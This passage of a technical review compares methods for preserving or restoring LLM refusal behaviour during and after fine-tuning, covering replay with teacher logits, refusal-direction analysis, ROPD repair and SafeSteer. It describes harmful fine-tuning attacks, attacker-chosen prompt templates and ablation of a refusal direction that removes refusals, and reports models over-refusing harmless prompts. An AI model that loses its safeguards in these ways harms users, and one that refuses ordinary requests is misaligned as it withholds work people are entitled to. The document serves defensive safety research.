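The students were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and three passes through the data. Every pass included the whole buffer, so a student saw each stored example nine times over the three tasks. The program also averaged the loss over task examples and stored examples separately, so one stored example could count for several times as much as one task example. Training on the stored examples without teacher outputs was therefore strong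 safety training, and a weaker version might have caused less over-refusal.

Mixing in the buffer also raised the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032 and changed how the program grouped examples into batches. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore ran a matched control with the same batches and updates but both switches off. Its average harmful-response rate differed from that of ordinary fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points, and its over-refusal rate by at most 2.9, so these changes explain little of the results below.

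### Erosion over a sequence of tasks

Without protection, both models became more harmful in all six orders of the three tasks. The table gives the percentage of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test that each model fulfilled after the third task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 52.1 |
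| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 33.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 19.6 |
| Average of the six orders | 68.7 | 33.5 |

Task orders that ended with science questions did the most damage. But when Llama learned science questions first, its rate rose only to 10.4%, so the harm a task does depends on what the model has learned before it. A later task could also partly reverse the damage. In the last order in the table, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% after the second task to 57.9% after the third. Training on only one kind of task also eroded refusal. Three rounds of code alone, with a third as much data, raised the rates by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

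A provider that tests a model after its first fine-tuning job therefore learns little about its state after the third. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a steadier decline in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its safety score, which combines refusal with truthfulness and social bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the model learned medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after code and 24.9 after two more subjects. The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered, since the score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six possible orders.

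In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the effect of order depended on the method. Moving from one order to another raised the harmful-response rate from 7.8% to 15.5% for a baseline that selected examples at random, but lowered it from 15.5% to 12.8% for the weight penalty EWC. A provider probably can't pick a safe order in advance, and customers choose the order anyway.

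### What each signal contributes

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared all four conditions on three of the six orders. Two of those three end with science questions, which is why ordinary fine-tuning looks somewhat worse here than in the six-order averages. The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and with 500 prompts from OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of the same kind. All figures are percentages.

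| | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard refusals | Llama: harmful | Llama: XSTest refusals | Llama: OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Examples alone | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Logits alone | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
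| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, training on the refusal examples almost eliminated harmful responses, but the model then refused two thirds of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Matching the teacher's logits prevented fine-tuning from eroding refusal but did little to strengthen it, and the model still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests.

Logit matching looks much better on Llama. Training on refusal examples prevented about 9 more harmful responses out of 240 than logit matching did, but it caused about 51 more refusals among XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Most providers would probably accept logit matching's slightly higher harmful-response rate to avoid those refusals.

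The two signals overlap, so adding refusal examples reduces harmful responses less with logit matching than with ordinary fine-tuning. On Mistral, the examples lowered the harmful-response rate by 39.6 points with logit matching and 68.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama, the reductions were 3.5 and 37.1 points, partly because logit matching had left so few harmful responses to remove. Combining the signals reduced over-refusal on XSTest, where the combined models refused far fewer prompts than those trained on examples alone. But the combined Mistral model still refused 60.5% of OR-Bench-hard prompts, and its harmful-response rate was 7.1%, compared with 1.0% for examples alone. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set both switches to 1 and tried no values between 0 and 1, so a better balance may exist.

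The contrast between refusal examples and teacher logits held up in runs with three random seeds. It also appeared in a single-order test of Gemma-2-9B, which initially fulfilled 2.1% of harmful requests and refused 79.0% of OR-Bench-hard prompts. Refusal examples alone lowered the first figure to 1.2% and raised the second to 91.6%. Teacher logits alone left the first at 2.1% and raised the second to 82.4%.

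Teacher outputs did better in an earlier comparison. Alssum and colleagues' tests with p = 0.1 included SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data and trains on the written answers. Its harmful-response rates were 5.8% on maths, 6.4% on film reviews and 7.2% on code, all higher than with dark experience replay. Their teacher had come straight from safety training, so it probably had less harmful behaviour to pass on than Mistral's starting model did. Their customer data also contained harmful examples, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only harmless tasks. Logits may still protect better than written refusals when the customer's data contains harmful examples, even though the written refusals were more protective on clean data.

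### A student inherits its teacher's faults

With logit matching, the student is about as good at refusing as the model it copies. Mistral's starting model complied with half of the harmful requests, and the student that matched it did nearly the same. Llama's starting model refused 72.4% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and its student refused 74.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning would have cut that over-refusal to 11.1%, but it would also have removed much of the refusal worth keeping.

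The 500 stored prompts were selected carefully, and the starting models had behaved well on all of them, but the students still kept the starting models' faults on other prompts. Matching logits on a few hundred prompts seems to preserve a model's behaviour on a much wider range of prompts. A provider with a weak teacher therefore has to improve the teacher first, as Ref-Teacher does by training one, or add a signal from another source.

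One way to add such a signal is to train differently on harmful and harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains on written refusals for harmful prompts and, for harmless ones, uses a KL term that ties the student to a reference model. This approach would suit Mistral, whose starting model complied too often with harmful requests but refused only 4.8% of XSTest prompts. It would suit Llama less well, because Llama's main fault was how it treated harmless prompts.

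The same return to earlier behaviour can happen without a teacher. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after fine-tuning, guided by the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned version. On Llama, it reduced the harmful-response rate from 38.3% to 20.3% and raised refusals on OR-Bench-hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both rates moved towards those of the starting model, so some of the added over-refusal may be Llama's original behaviour returning, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe the result as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

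### Task scores and the mix of stored examples

Task scores barely differed between the four conditions. The code score measures how similar the model's code is to the correct code. Mistral scored 9.8 before fine-tuning and between 53.2 and 54.1 after. Llama rose from 7.3 to between 52.8 and 53.9. The Mistral models that refused 3.9% and 66.4% of OR-Bench-hard prompts scored less than one point apart on code. Models trained with the buffer also forgot slightly less of their earlier tasks, which would make them look like the better product.

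Changing the mix of stored examples reduces this hidden drawback. For two task orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the buffer at 500 examples but made half of them harmless. They used both the stored examples and the teacher outputs in these runs.

| | Code last, 70:30 | Code last, 50:50 | Science last, 70:30 | Science last, 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 8.3 | 13.8 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
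| XSTest refusals | 17.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| OR-Bench-hard refusals | 58.8 | 48.0 | 64.6 | 50.0 |

With science questions last, the 50:50 buffer reduced over-refusal by 14.6 points and increased harmful responses by only 1.2 points, which is a good trade-off. With code last, it reduced over-refusal by 10.8 points but increased harmful responses by 5.5. Even with this buffer, Mistral refused about half of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, up from 13.0% at the start. The buffer also held 100 fewer refusals, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of more harmless examples from that of fewer harmful ones.

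*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Portuguese-language model. When its safety training included more refusals but no additional general data, the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. In tests that varied this share directly, over-refusal fell until general data made up half of the mix, but safety began to weaken at 40%. Each setting had only 34 over-refusal prompts, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

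The total amount of safety data also matters. *DataRx* (2026) reports that using a larger share of it during maths fine-tuning generally led to fewer harmful responses and more refusals on XSTest in three models, including the same version of Mistral. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that each increase improved safety less than the last, while over-refusal kept rising. Both the mix and the amount may have affected the results of Alssum and colleagues, who define their buffer as unsafe prompts with refusals only.

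### Whether keeping the refusal direction keeps a model safe

Several research groups have proposed protecting refusal by constraining the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, most sharply at the beginning, and argued that this drift is a major cause of lost safety. They added a penalty for changing how far the model's activations extend along the original direction. In the version that worked best without added safety data, the penalty is strong early in training and then switches off.

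On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and 20.5% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Accuracy on the reasoning task was about the same with and without the penalty. The penalty also kept the direction closer to its original position, as Du and colleagues' explanation predicts. However, the penalty applies to every layer and every token of the training answers, so it may have worked partly by limiting changes to the model in general.

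Two later studies report similar patterns. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked a group of directions linked to refusal, which moved steadily away from their original positions as the model became more compliant. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated a related direction, which represents harmfulness, by an average of 54.4°. A defence that restored most of the models' tendency to open with a refusal reduced the angle to 20.4°.

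Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the link does not hold once the training signals are separate. They extracted the refusal direction again after fine-tuning and measured its cosine similarity to the starting model's.

| | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: harmful (%) | Llama: similarity | Llama: harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6 | 0.891 | 38.3 |
| Examples alone | 0.718 | 1.0 | 0.827 | 1.2 |
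| Logits alone | 0.976 | 46.7 | 0.995 | 4.9 |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1 | 0.992 | 1.4 |

On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning turned the direction by about 43° and training on refusal examples turned it by about 44°, yet ordinary fine-tuning produced the most harmful model in the comparison and training on refusal examples produced the least harmful. Logit matching turned the direction by only about 13°, and the resulting model fulfilled 46.7% of harmful requests. On Llama, the safest model was again the one whose direction had moved the most.

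These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues. Similarity to the original direction measures how much a model has changed, not whether it improved. Du and colleagues began with a Llama 2 model that resisted nearly all attacks, so staying close to it kept a model safe. The Mistral model was already unsafe before fine-tuning, and changing little left it unsafe. A provider could retest a model if the direction rotates a lot, but a small rotation doesn't establish that the model is safe.

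Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether refusal still depended on the direction. They removed each model's own direction from its activations and gave each model 60 harmful prompts. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the starting Llama model, 71% after logit matching, and only 6% after training on examples. The model trained on examples had refused essentially every prompt before the removal. The written refusals had apparently taught Llama to refuse through some other mechanism. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where the removal eliminated 32% of refusals after logit matching and 19% after training on examples.

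The other route could be a different single direction, a different layer or several directions at once. The experiment looked at only one layer per model, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities. Separate evidence suggests that some refusals involve several directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on some sets of harmful prompts, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety.

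The refusal direction may still work as a filter, which is how Ham and colleagues use it. A filter only has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones within a single frozen teacher, and Llama's direction still separated the prompts used to calculate it even after refusal no longer depended on it.

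## ROPD: two teachers to repair a fine-tuned model

ROPD (Routing-based On-Policy Distillation) repairs a model that has already lost its refusal behaviour, whereas most of the methods described so far try to preserve that behaviour while the model learns the customer's task. A provider might need this repair when a tuned model fails its safety tests, and a company might need it after adopting a model or LoRA adapter that somebody else trained. Repeating all of safety training for every customised model would take too much computation, according to *TRACE* (2026), which proposes another repair method.

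Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, train the damaged model with two frozen teachers. The original aligned model supplies the targets on harmful prompts, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model supplies them on the customer's task. The student starts from the fine-tuned weights, so it already has the task skill and mainly has to learn to refuse again. (This is a different group from the Guo, Wu and Yiu who tested SafeAnchor.)

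### The routing rule

The repair data consist of task examples and harmful prompts from a safety dataset. Each example x carries a label s(x) that records which set it came from, and the label decides which teacher supplies the target distribution q at every position t:

qₜ = π_task(· | x₍<t₎) if s(x) = task

qₜ = π_safe(· | x₍<t₎) if s(x) = harmful

Here x₍<t₎ is the text before position t, π_task is the fine-tuned model and π_safe is the original aligned one. The task teacher would answer many harmful prompts, but the program never uses it on prompts labelled harmful. The student starts out identical to the task teacher, so the loss on task examples is initially zero. That loss rises only if learning to refuse changes how the student does the task, and it then pushes the student back toward the task teacher.

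The rule depends on correct labels, which Guo and colleagues had because they assembled both sets themselves. A provider that used a customer's whole file as task data might include harmful examples it hadn't noticed. The program would send those to the fine-tuned model, which would teach the student to keep answering them. The provider would need to screen the file first, perhaps with a filter like Ref-Teacher's.

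### The top-K loss

At each position, the loss compares the student with the chosen teacher on the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely. It pools all the other tokens into a single remainder:

ℓₜ = Σᵥ qₜ(v) ln(qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)) + q̄ₜ ln(q̄ₜ / p̄ₜ)

The sum runs over the teacher's top K tokens, pₜ is the student's distribution, and q̄ₜ and p̄ₜ are the total probabilities the teacher and student assign to all other tokens. Training minimises the average of ℓₜ over positions and examples.

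Suppose K = 2 and the student is about to begin its reply to a harmful prompt.

| | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Everything else | Pooled remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Student | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The loss is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.75) = 0.877 + 0.277 − 0.201, or about 0.95 nats. The KL divergence over the four separate columns is about 0.97, so pooling lowers it only slightly here. Although "Sure" isn't in the teacher's top two, training still lowers its logit, because most of the student's excess probability in the remainder is on that token.

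Without the last term, the student could minimise the loss by giving "I" 0.78, "Sorry" 0.22 and every other token zero, which would make it more certain than its teacher. With the term, the loss is lowest when the student leaves 0.10 for the other tokens. The loss doesn't depend on how the student divides that 0.10, so putting all of it on "Sure" would not raise the loss. This matters less in practice, since Guo and colleagues used K = 50. Dark experience replay instead matches every logit.

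### Whether it is on-policy

Despite its name, ROPD does not appear to be on-policy distillation. The published algorithm takes batches from a fixed set of prompts and answers and calculates the loss at every position. The student never writes an answer for a teacher to score.

In the usual form of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, described in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), the student writes a response and the teacher for that prompt's subject scores the student's tokens. Developers of several recent frontier models have used this method to combine skills from specialist models. ROPD also sends each whole prompt to one teacher, but the student doesn't generate responses. Guo and colleagues write of routing each token, but each label applies to a whole example, so all its tokens go to the same teacher. *MOPD-Router* (2026) describes a method that does choose and weight teachers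 token by token.

Training on a fixed corpus takes less compute, but the stored answers then matter. The algorithm doesn't specify whether the harmful prompts come with refusals or with harmful answers. Harmful answers could weaken the safety teacher's signal after the first few tokens, as they may have done in learning without forgetting.

### Why the prompt template matters

Before a model sees a user's message, software wraps it in a prompt template, a fixed arrangement of text and markers. Llama 2's chat template, for instance, puts special markers around the message to show that it is an instruction. The damage from fine-tuning can depend heavily on the template.

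Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems in a plain-text template. The model then gave very harmful answers to 57.5% of a set of harmful requests when tested in the same template, and to 4.9% when tested in a simple chat template. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 16.3% and 2.8%. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt (an instruction to behave safely) and adding one when deploying the model. This gave a rate of 1.1%, compared with 18.1% when the safety prompt was present in both training and testing.

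A repair can depend on the template in the same way, and whoever makes the repair may not know which template the attacker used. Guo and colleagues therefore tried three: a minimal template, the model's own chat template and a custom one written by the attacker. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on a customer's task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They then repaired each model and tested it on 700 other BeaverTails prompts, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge.

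A provider that runs the fine-tuning job can usually find out the template, but the problem is more serious for a company that downloads a tuned model or adapter.

### The rival repairs

Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four other methods, only some of which their inventors designed for the same purpose.

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) proposes RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model's weights to restore refusal. To get the vector, one trains a copy of the aligned model on about 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracts the copy's weights from the aligned model's. In the paper's own tests, on models tuned with LoRA on harmless data, adding half the vector reduced the harmful-response rate from 18.6% to 5.1%.

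*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Guo and colleagues call rollback. The method averages the fine-tuned model's activations over 256 harmful prompts, at a layer two thirds of the way through, and looks for the weights that would do most to bring this average back to the aligned model's. In each of up to 20 rounds, it copies about 0.2% of the weights from the aligned model. If task performance drops by more than 5%, it can start again, this time undoing a fifth of the copied weights in each round.

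SSRD trains the model's internal representations of harmful prompts towards safe ones. Soft-SFT limits how far the first five tokens of an answer can drift from the aligned model's predictions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which introduced Soft-SFT, applies this limit during the customer's fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on a text-to-SQL dataset, it kept the harmful-response rate at 3.2%, compared with 15.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and barely reduced the task score. Its weak results as a repair are therefore not evidence against using it during fine-tuning.

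### Results on text-to-SQL

In the main experiment, models turn questions into SQL database queries and are scored on the share of queries that exactly match the reference. The table covers attacks that used each model's own chat template. Each cell gives the SQL score and then the harmful-response rate in percent, measured under the same template as the repair. The unrepaired models have figures only for the chat template.

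| | Llama-2-7B: chat | Llama-2-7B: minimal | Qwen2.5-7B: chat | Qwen2.5-7B: minimal | Gemma-2-9B: chat | Gemma-2-9B: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 0.000 / 1.7 | 0.000 / 18.6 | 0.000 / 9.3 | 0.056 / 29.6 | 0.000 / 2.4 | 0.000 / 6.7 |
| Fine-tuned, unrepaired | 0.611 / 62.1 | – | 0.696 / 61.6 | – | 0.693 / 63.3 | – |
| ROPD | 0.626 / 2.4 | 0.566 / 28.3 | 0.696 / 7.9 | 0.562 / 22.6 | 0.689 / 5.3 | 0.586 / 11.6 |
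| SSRD | 0.582 / 3.1 | 0.481 / 46.3 | 0.671 / 12.1 | 0.386 / 48.1 | 0.661 / 5.3 | 0.121 / 6.1 |
| RESTA | 0.600 / 6.3 | 0.036 / 53.1 | 0.694 / 14.9 | 0.060 / 66.4 | 0.686 / 5.6 | 0.079 / 45.7 |
| Soft-SFT | 0.358 / 6.3 | 0.000 / 49.9 | 0.642 / 30.3 | 0.442 / 51.3 | 0.634 / 28.7 | 0.006 / 64.6 |
| Rollback | 0.588 / 30.9 | 0.411 / 28.9 | 0.685 / 13.3 | 0.290 / 23.1 | 0.676 / 5.4 | 0.079 / 41.7 |

With a chat-template repair, ROPD cut Llama-2's harmful-response rate from 62.1% to 2.4%, close to the original model's 1.7%, and the SQL score rose slightly. SSRD and RESTA came fairly close to this result on all three models. SSRD did worse when the attack had used the minimal template. After a chat-template repair, its SQL score was 0.239 on Llama-2 and 0.221 on Gemma-2, compared with 0.596 and 0.685 for ROPD.

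ROPD's lead is larger when the repair uses the minimal template. It has the best SQL score on every model, and only SSRD on Gemma-2 has a lower harmful-response rate, but SSRD loses most of the task skill there. The models had learned SQL under the chat template, so the change of template may account for some of the accuracy the other methods lost. We can't tell how much without figures for the unrepaired models under the minimal template. ROPD can carry the skill over to the new template because it trains on task examples during the repair, which RESTA and rollback don't do.

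The pattern was similar on two other tasks, summarising chat conversations and writing shell commands. Under the chat template, ROPD reduced the harmful-response rate from around 60% to the low teens or below on all three models. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on summarisation, the rate fell from 61.1% to 1.6%, while the score for overlap with the reference summaries went from 0.431 to 0.430.

The comparison with rollback needs caution. Yang, Tao and colleagues, who developed rollback, tested it on 125 fine-tuned models, including Llama-2-7B on the same three tasks with up to 1,500 harmful BeaverTails examples. The average harmful-response rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. When Guo and colleagues applied rollback to Llama-2, the harmful-response rate was still 30.9% even when the attack and repair templates matched. After an attack with the custom template, the unrepaired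 model's rate was 65.0%. Repair with a minimal template lowered it to 19.4%, but repair with a chat template raised it to 84.0%, and with a custom template to 87.0%. A repair that makes the model worse suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation.

RESTA may have a similar problem. Guo and colleagues ran each method with the settings from its own paper, but Yang, Tao and colleagues found that RESTA's default settings didn't produce an effective safety vector. They had to train for longer with larger batches, and even then RESTA badly damaged performance on several tasks.

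### Repairs that act when the model is in use

Some newer methods use the fine-tuned model unchanged for ordinary prompts and treat suspicious ones differently. SLDR, which Zhang and colleagues compared with STAR-DSS, trains a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The adapter changes only two layers: the one that most strengthens refusal when its weights are scaled up, and the one that most weakens it. SLDR compares each prompt's activation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the adapter on if the prompt is closer to the harmful ones.

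On film reviews, SLDR reduced Llama-3.1's average harmful-response rate from 11.5% to 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at about 92%. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small network that runs beside the fine-tuned model so that harmful prompts get a refusal. The network reduced harmful-response rates from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of the fine-tuned model's on average.

These rates are lower than ROPD's, though the initial damage was also milder. The protection depends on a separate component that detects harmful prompts. A provider that hosts the model can keep that component running, but a customer who has the weights can remove it. ROPD avoids this problem because it produces one ordinary set of weights with no separate component. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) does the same by writing the original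 model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights, without any training.

### What each teacher contributes

Guo and colleagues tried different task teachers on Llama-2, using the minimal template for both the attack and the repair. The figures are again the SQL score and the harmful-response rate.

| Teachers | Tested under minimal template | Tested under chat template |
|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired) | 0.603 / 62.7 | 0.600 / 26.6 |
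| Safety and fine-tuned task teacher | 0.607 / 20.1 | 0.617 / 2.4 |
| Safety and clean task teacher | 0.692 / 25.3 | 0.667 / 2.4 |
| Safety teacher only | 0.563 / 23.0 | 0.536 / 1.9 |

The safety teacher accounts for nearly all of the restored refusal. Removing the task teacher modestly lowers the SQL score under the minimal template, from 0.607 to 0.563. The student starts with the customer's skill, and training on harmful prompts alone erases little of it.

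A clean task teacher, trained only on SQL examples, raises the score to 0.692, well above the score of the model being repaired. Guo and colleagues still prefer to use the fine-tuned model as the teacher because it saves a training run. A clean teacher also requires task data free of harmful examples. A provider with such data could fine-tune the aligned model on it and deliver that model, which might need much less repair, or none.

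These tests measured only the task score and the harmful-response rate, so they don't show whether the repair increased over-refusal.

### How much data and time a repair takes

The repairs in the main results used 1,500 examples, 250 of which were harmful prompts. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of repair data on Llama-2 after an attack with the chat template, and tested every model with that template.

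| Task examples | Harmful prompts | Chat repair: SQL score / harmful (%) | Minimal repair: SQL score / harmful (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 0.553 / 17.6 | 0.499 / 41.6 | 7.2 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 0.626 / 2.4 | 0.612 / 35.6 | 15.3 |
| 2,500 | 750 | 0.619 / 9.3 | 0.615 / 32.9 | 26.2 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.634 / 1.8 | 0.608 / 26.0 | 62.6 |

The biggest safety gain, from 17.6% to 2.4%, came with slightly fewer harmful prompts and about a thousand more task examples. The extra examples may have helped by adding weight updates. Chance may also have contributed, since tripling the harmful prompts then raised the rate to 9.3%. A provider should probably not give much weight to differences of a few points here.

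In a separate timing test on Gemma-2, ROPD took 15.7 minutes, compared with 12.1 for RESTA, 13.1 for soft-SFT and 4.5 for SSRD, which used only 50 examples. Rollback took almost two hours because it searches for weights on the CPU. Yang, Tao and colleagues report that moving part of this search to a GPU roughly halves the time.

One reason repair takes so little data may be that fine-tuning leaves much of the model's refusal mechanism intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could raise an aligned model's harmful-response rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. In one such model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew faster. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the harmful-response rate without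 changing any weights.

### What the repaired model inherits

A user may be able to change the template after the repair. To measure the effect, Guo and colleagues took the Llama-2 models they had attacked and repaired under the chat template and tested them under all three templates. The table gives harmful-response rates in percent.

| | Minimal | Chat | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 18.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
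| ROPD | 19.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SSRD | 22.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 24.1 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Soft-SFT | 36.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Rollback | 42.3 | 30.9 | 2.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the rise under the minimal template that current repairs work only for particular prompts and don't durably change the weights. That may be true of soft-SFT and rollback, whose rates are about twice the original model's. It is less convincing for ROPD, because the student stays within about one point of the original model under every template, although it trained under only one. So most of the 19.7% was there before the attack. As with the logit matching that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested, the student is about as safe as its teacher.

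Inheritance doesn't explain the failure in the other direction. When the attack used the chat template and the repair used the minimal one, the repaired model still answered 35.6% of harmful prompts under the chat template, compared with 1.7% for the original model. Using 6,500 repair examples reduced this only to 26.0%. The 28.3% in the main results comes from testing the same kind of repair under the minimal template, so it understates the risk from a user who keeps the attacker's template.

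Guo and colleagues advise defenders to repair under the chat template, regardless of which template the attacker used. Their main results support this only for users who also stay with the chat template, because after attacks with the minimal or custom template, they include the chat-repaired model's rate under the chat template but not under the attacker's. A cautious provider would mix several templates into the repair data and test the finished model under each.

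Repairing the student under more templates wouldn't remove the safety teacher's own faults under those templates. Giving the teacher a safer template than the student's could help. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the untouched Llama-2 model gave very harmful answers to 11.75% of requests in a minimal text template, and to none in the chat template with Meta's recommended safety prompt.

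## SafeSteer and OPSA: a safety teacher made from the model itself

A provider can also make a safety teacher by changing how the student's own starting model runs, without training a second model. SafeSteer adds a refusal direction to the model's activations, while OPSA puts a hidden safety instruction in front of the prompt. In both methods, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies token probabilities for them, so both are on-policy in the usual sense, unlike ROPD. Both add safety to an existing chat or reasoning model, and neither paper trains on a customer's task, so applying them to customer fine-tuning is an inference.

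### How SafeSteer makes and uses its teacher

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, build on Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction largely controls refusal. (This is a different group from the Li, Liu and colleagues who studied token-level data selection.) The method has five steps:

1. Compare the starting model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to get the refusal direction d.
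2. Choose a layer and add d to the activation h entering it, at every token, so that the layer receives h + d. The model with this addition is the teacher.
3. Have the teacher write eight short refusals to each harmless instruction. At each position, give one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probability the added direction raised by the largest factor. Keep the 50 tokens with the most votes.
4. Have the student, which starts as an unaltered copy of the model, write eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts.
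5. At every position in those answers, compare the student's and teacher's probabilities for the 50 tokens, and update the student.

The third step depends on the teacher writing the text. When Li and colleagues used text from the unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead, line breaks filled the list, and the resulting student gave harmful responses on JailbreakBench 75% of the time, up from 1% before training. The list also depends on the length of the refusals. One-token refusals produce openings such as "Sorry", while refusals of five or seven tokens add words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

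For an answer of T tokens, the loss is:

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p_student(v) ln(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

The inner sum runs over only the 50 safety tokens. If it ran over the whole vocabulary, it would be the KL divergence from student to teacher. SafeSteer applies the loss at every position in the answer, but the loss does not depend on how the teacher ranks the thousands of other tokens.

Truncating the sum also changes the probabilities that training would converge to. The expression p ln(p/q) is lowest when the student's probability p is q/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability q. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and no other safety token is likely at that position, the published loss, taken literally, would bring the student's probability to about 0.33 instead of the 0.90 that a full KL term would produce.

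Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the loss a true KL divergence over those tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the average harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 0.2%, but lowered the average ability score from 69.2 to 66.1. They attribute this to the rescaled loss inflating the probabilities of safety tokens at the expense of all the others.

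### A teacher that refuses almost everything

The steered teacher refuses harmless requests too. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, the Qwen2.5 teacher replied that cleaning one wasn't safe. Li and colleagues gave each model 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions. The figures are the percentages of answers that contained a typical refusal phrase.

| | Starting model | Teacher | Student |
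|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2 | 96.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 94.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the student does not over-refuse fits the Llama students, but refusals roughly doubled on the Qwen models, from 18 to 32 prompts and from 11 to 22, though they stayed low. AlpacaEval also consists of general instructions, so it is a weak test of over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as those in XSTest.

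Li and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to safety tokens. As evidence, they compared the models' last-layer activations on 300 AlpacaEval prompts. The student's activations almost coincided with the starting model's, while the teacher's formed a separate cluster.

The choice of training prompts may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The student trains only on harmful prompts, so it never learns from the teacher's refusals of harmless ones. Training is also short, with one pass through 100 prompts. The paper doesn't report the AlpacaEval refusal rate of a student trained on the full vocabulary, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the token list. It does report that full-vocabulary training lowered the average maths and coding score, from 45.5 to 43.2 on Llama-3-8B but only from 59.0 to 58.6 on Qwen3-4B.

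The next table gives SafeSteer's main results. The harmful-response rate is an average over seven tests, and the ability score is an average over five tests of knowledge, instruction-following, maths and coding.

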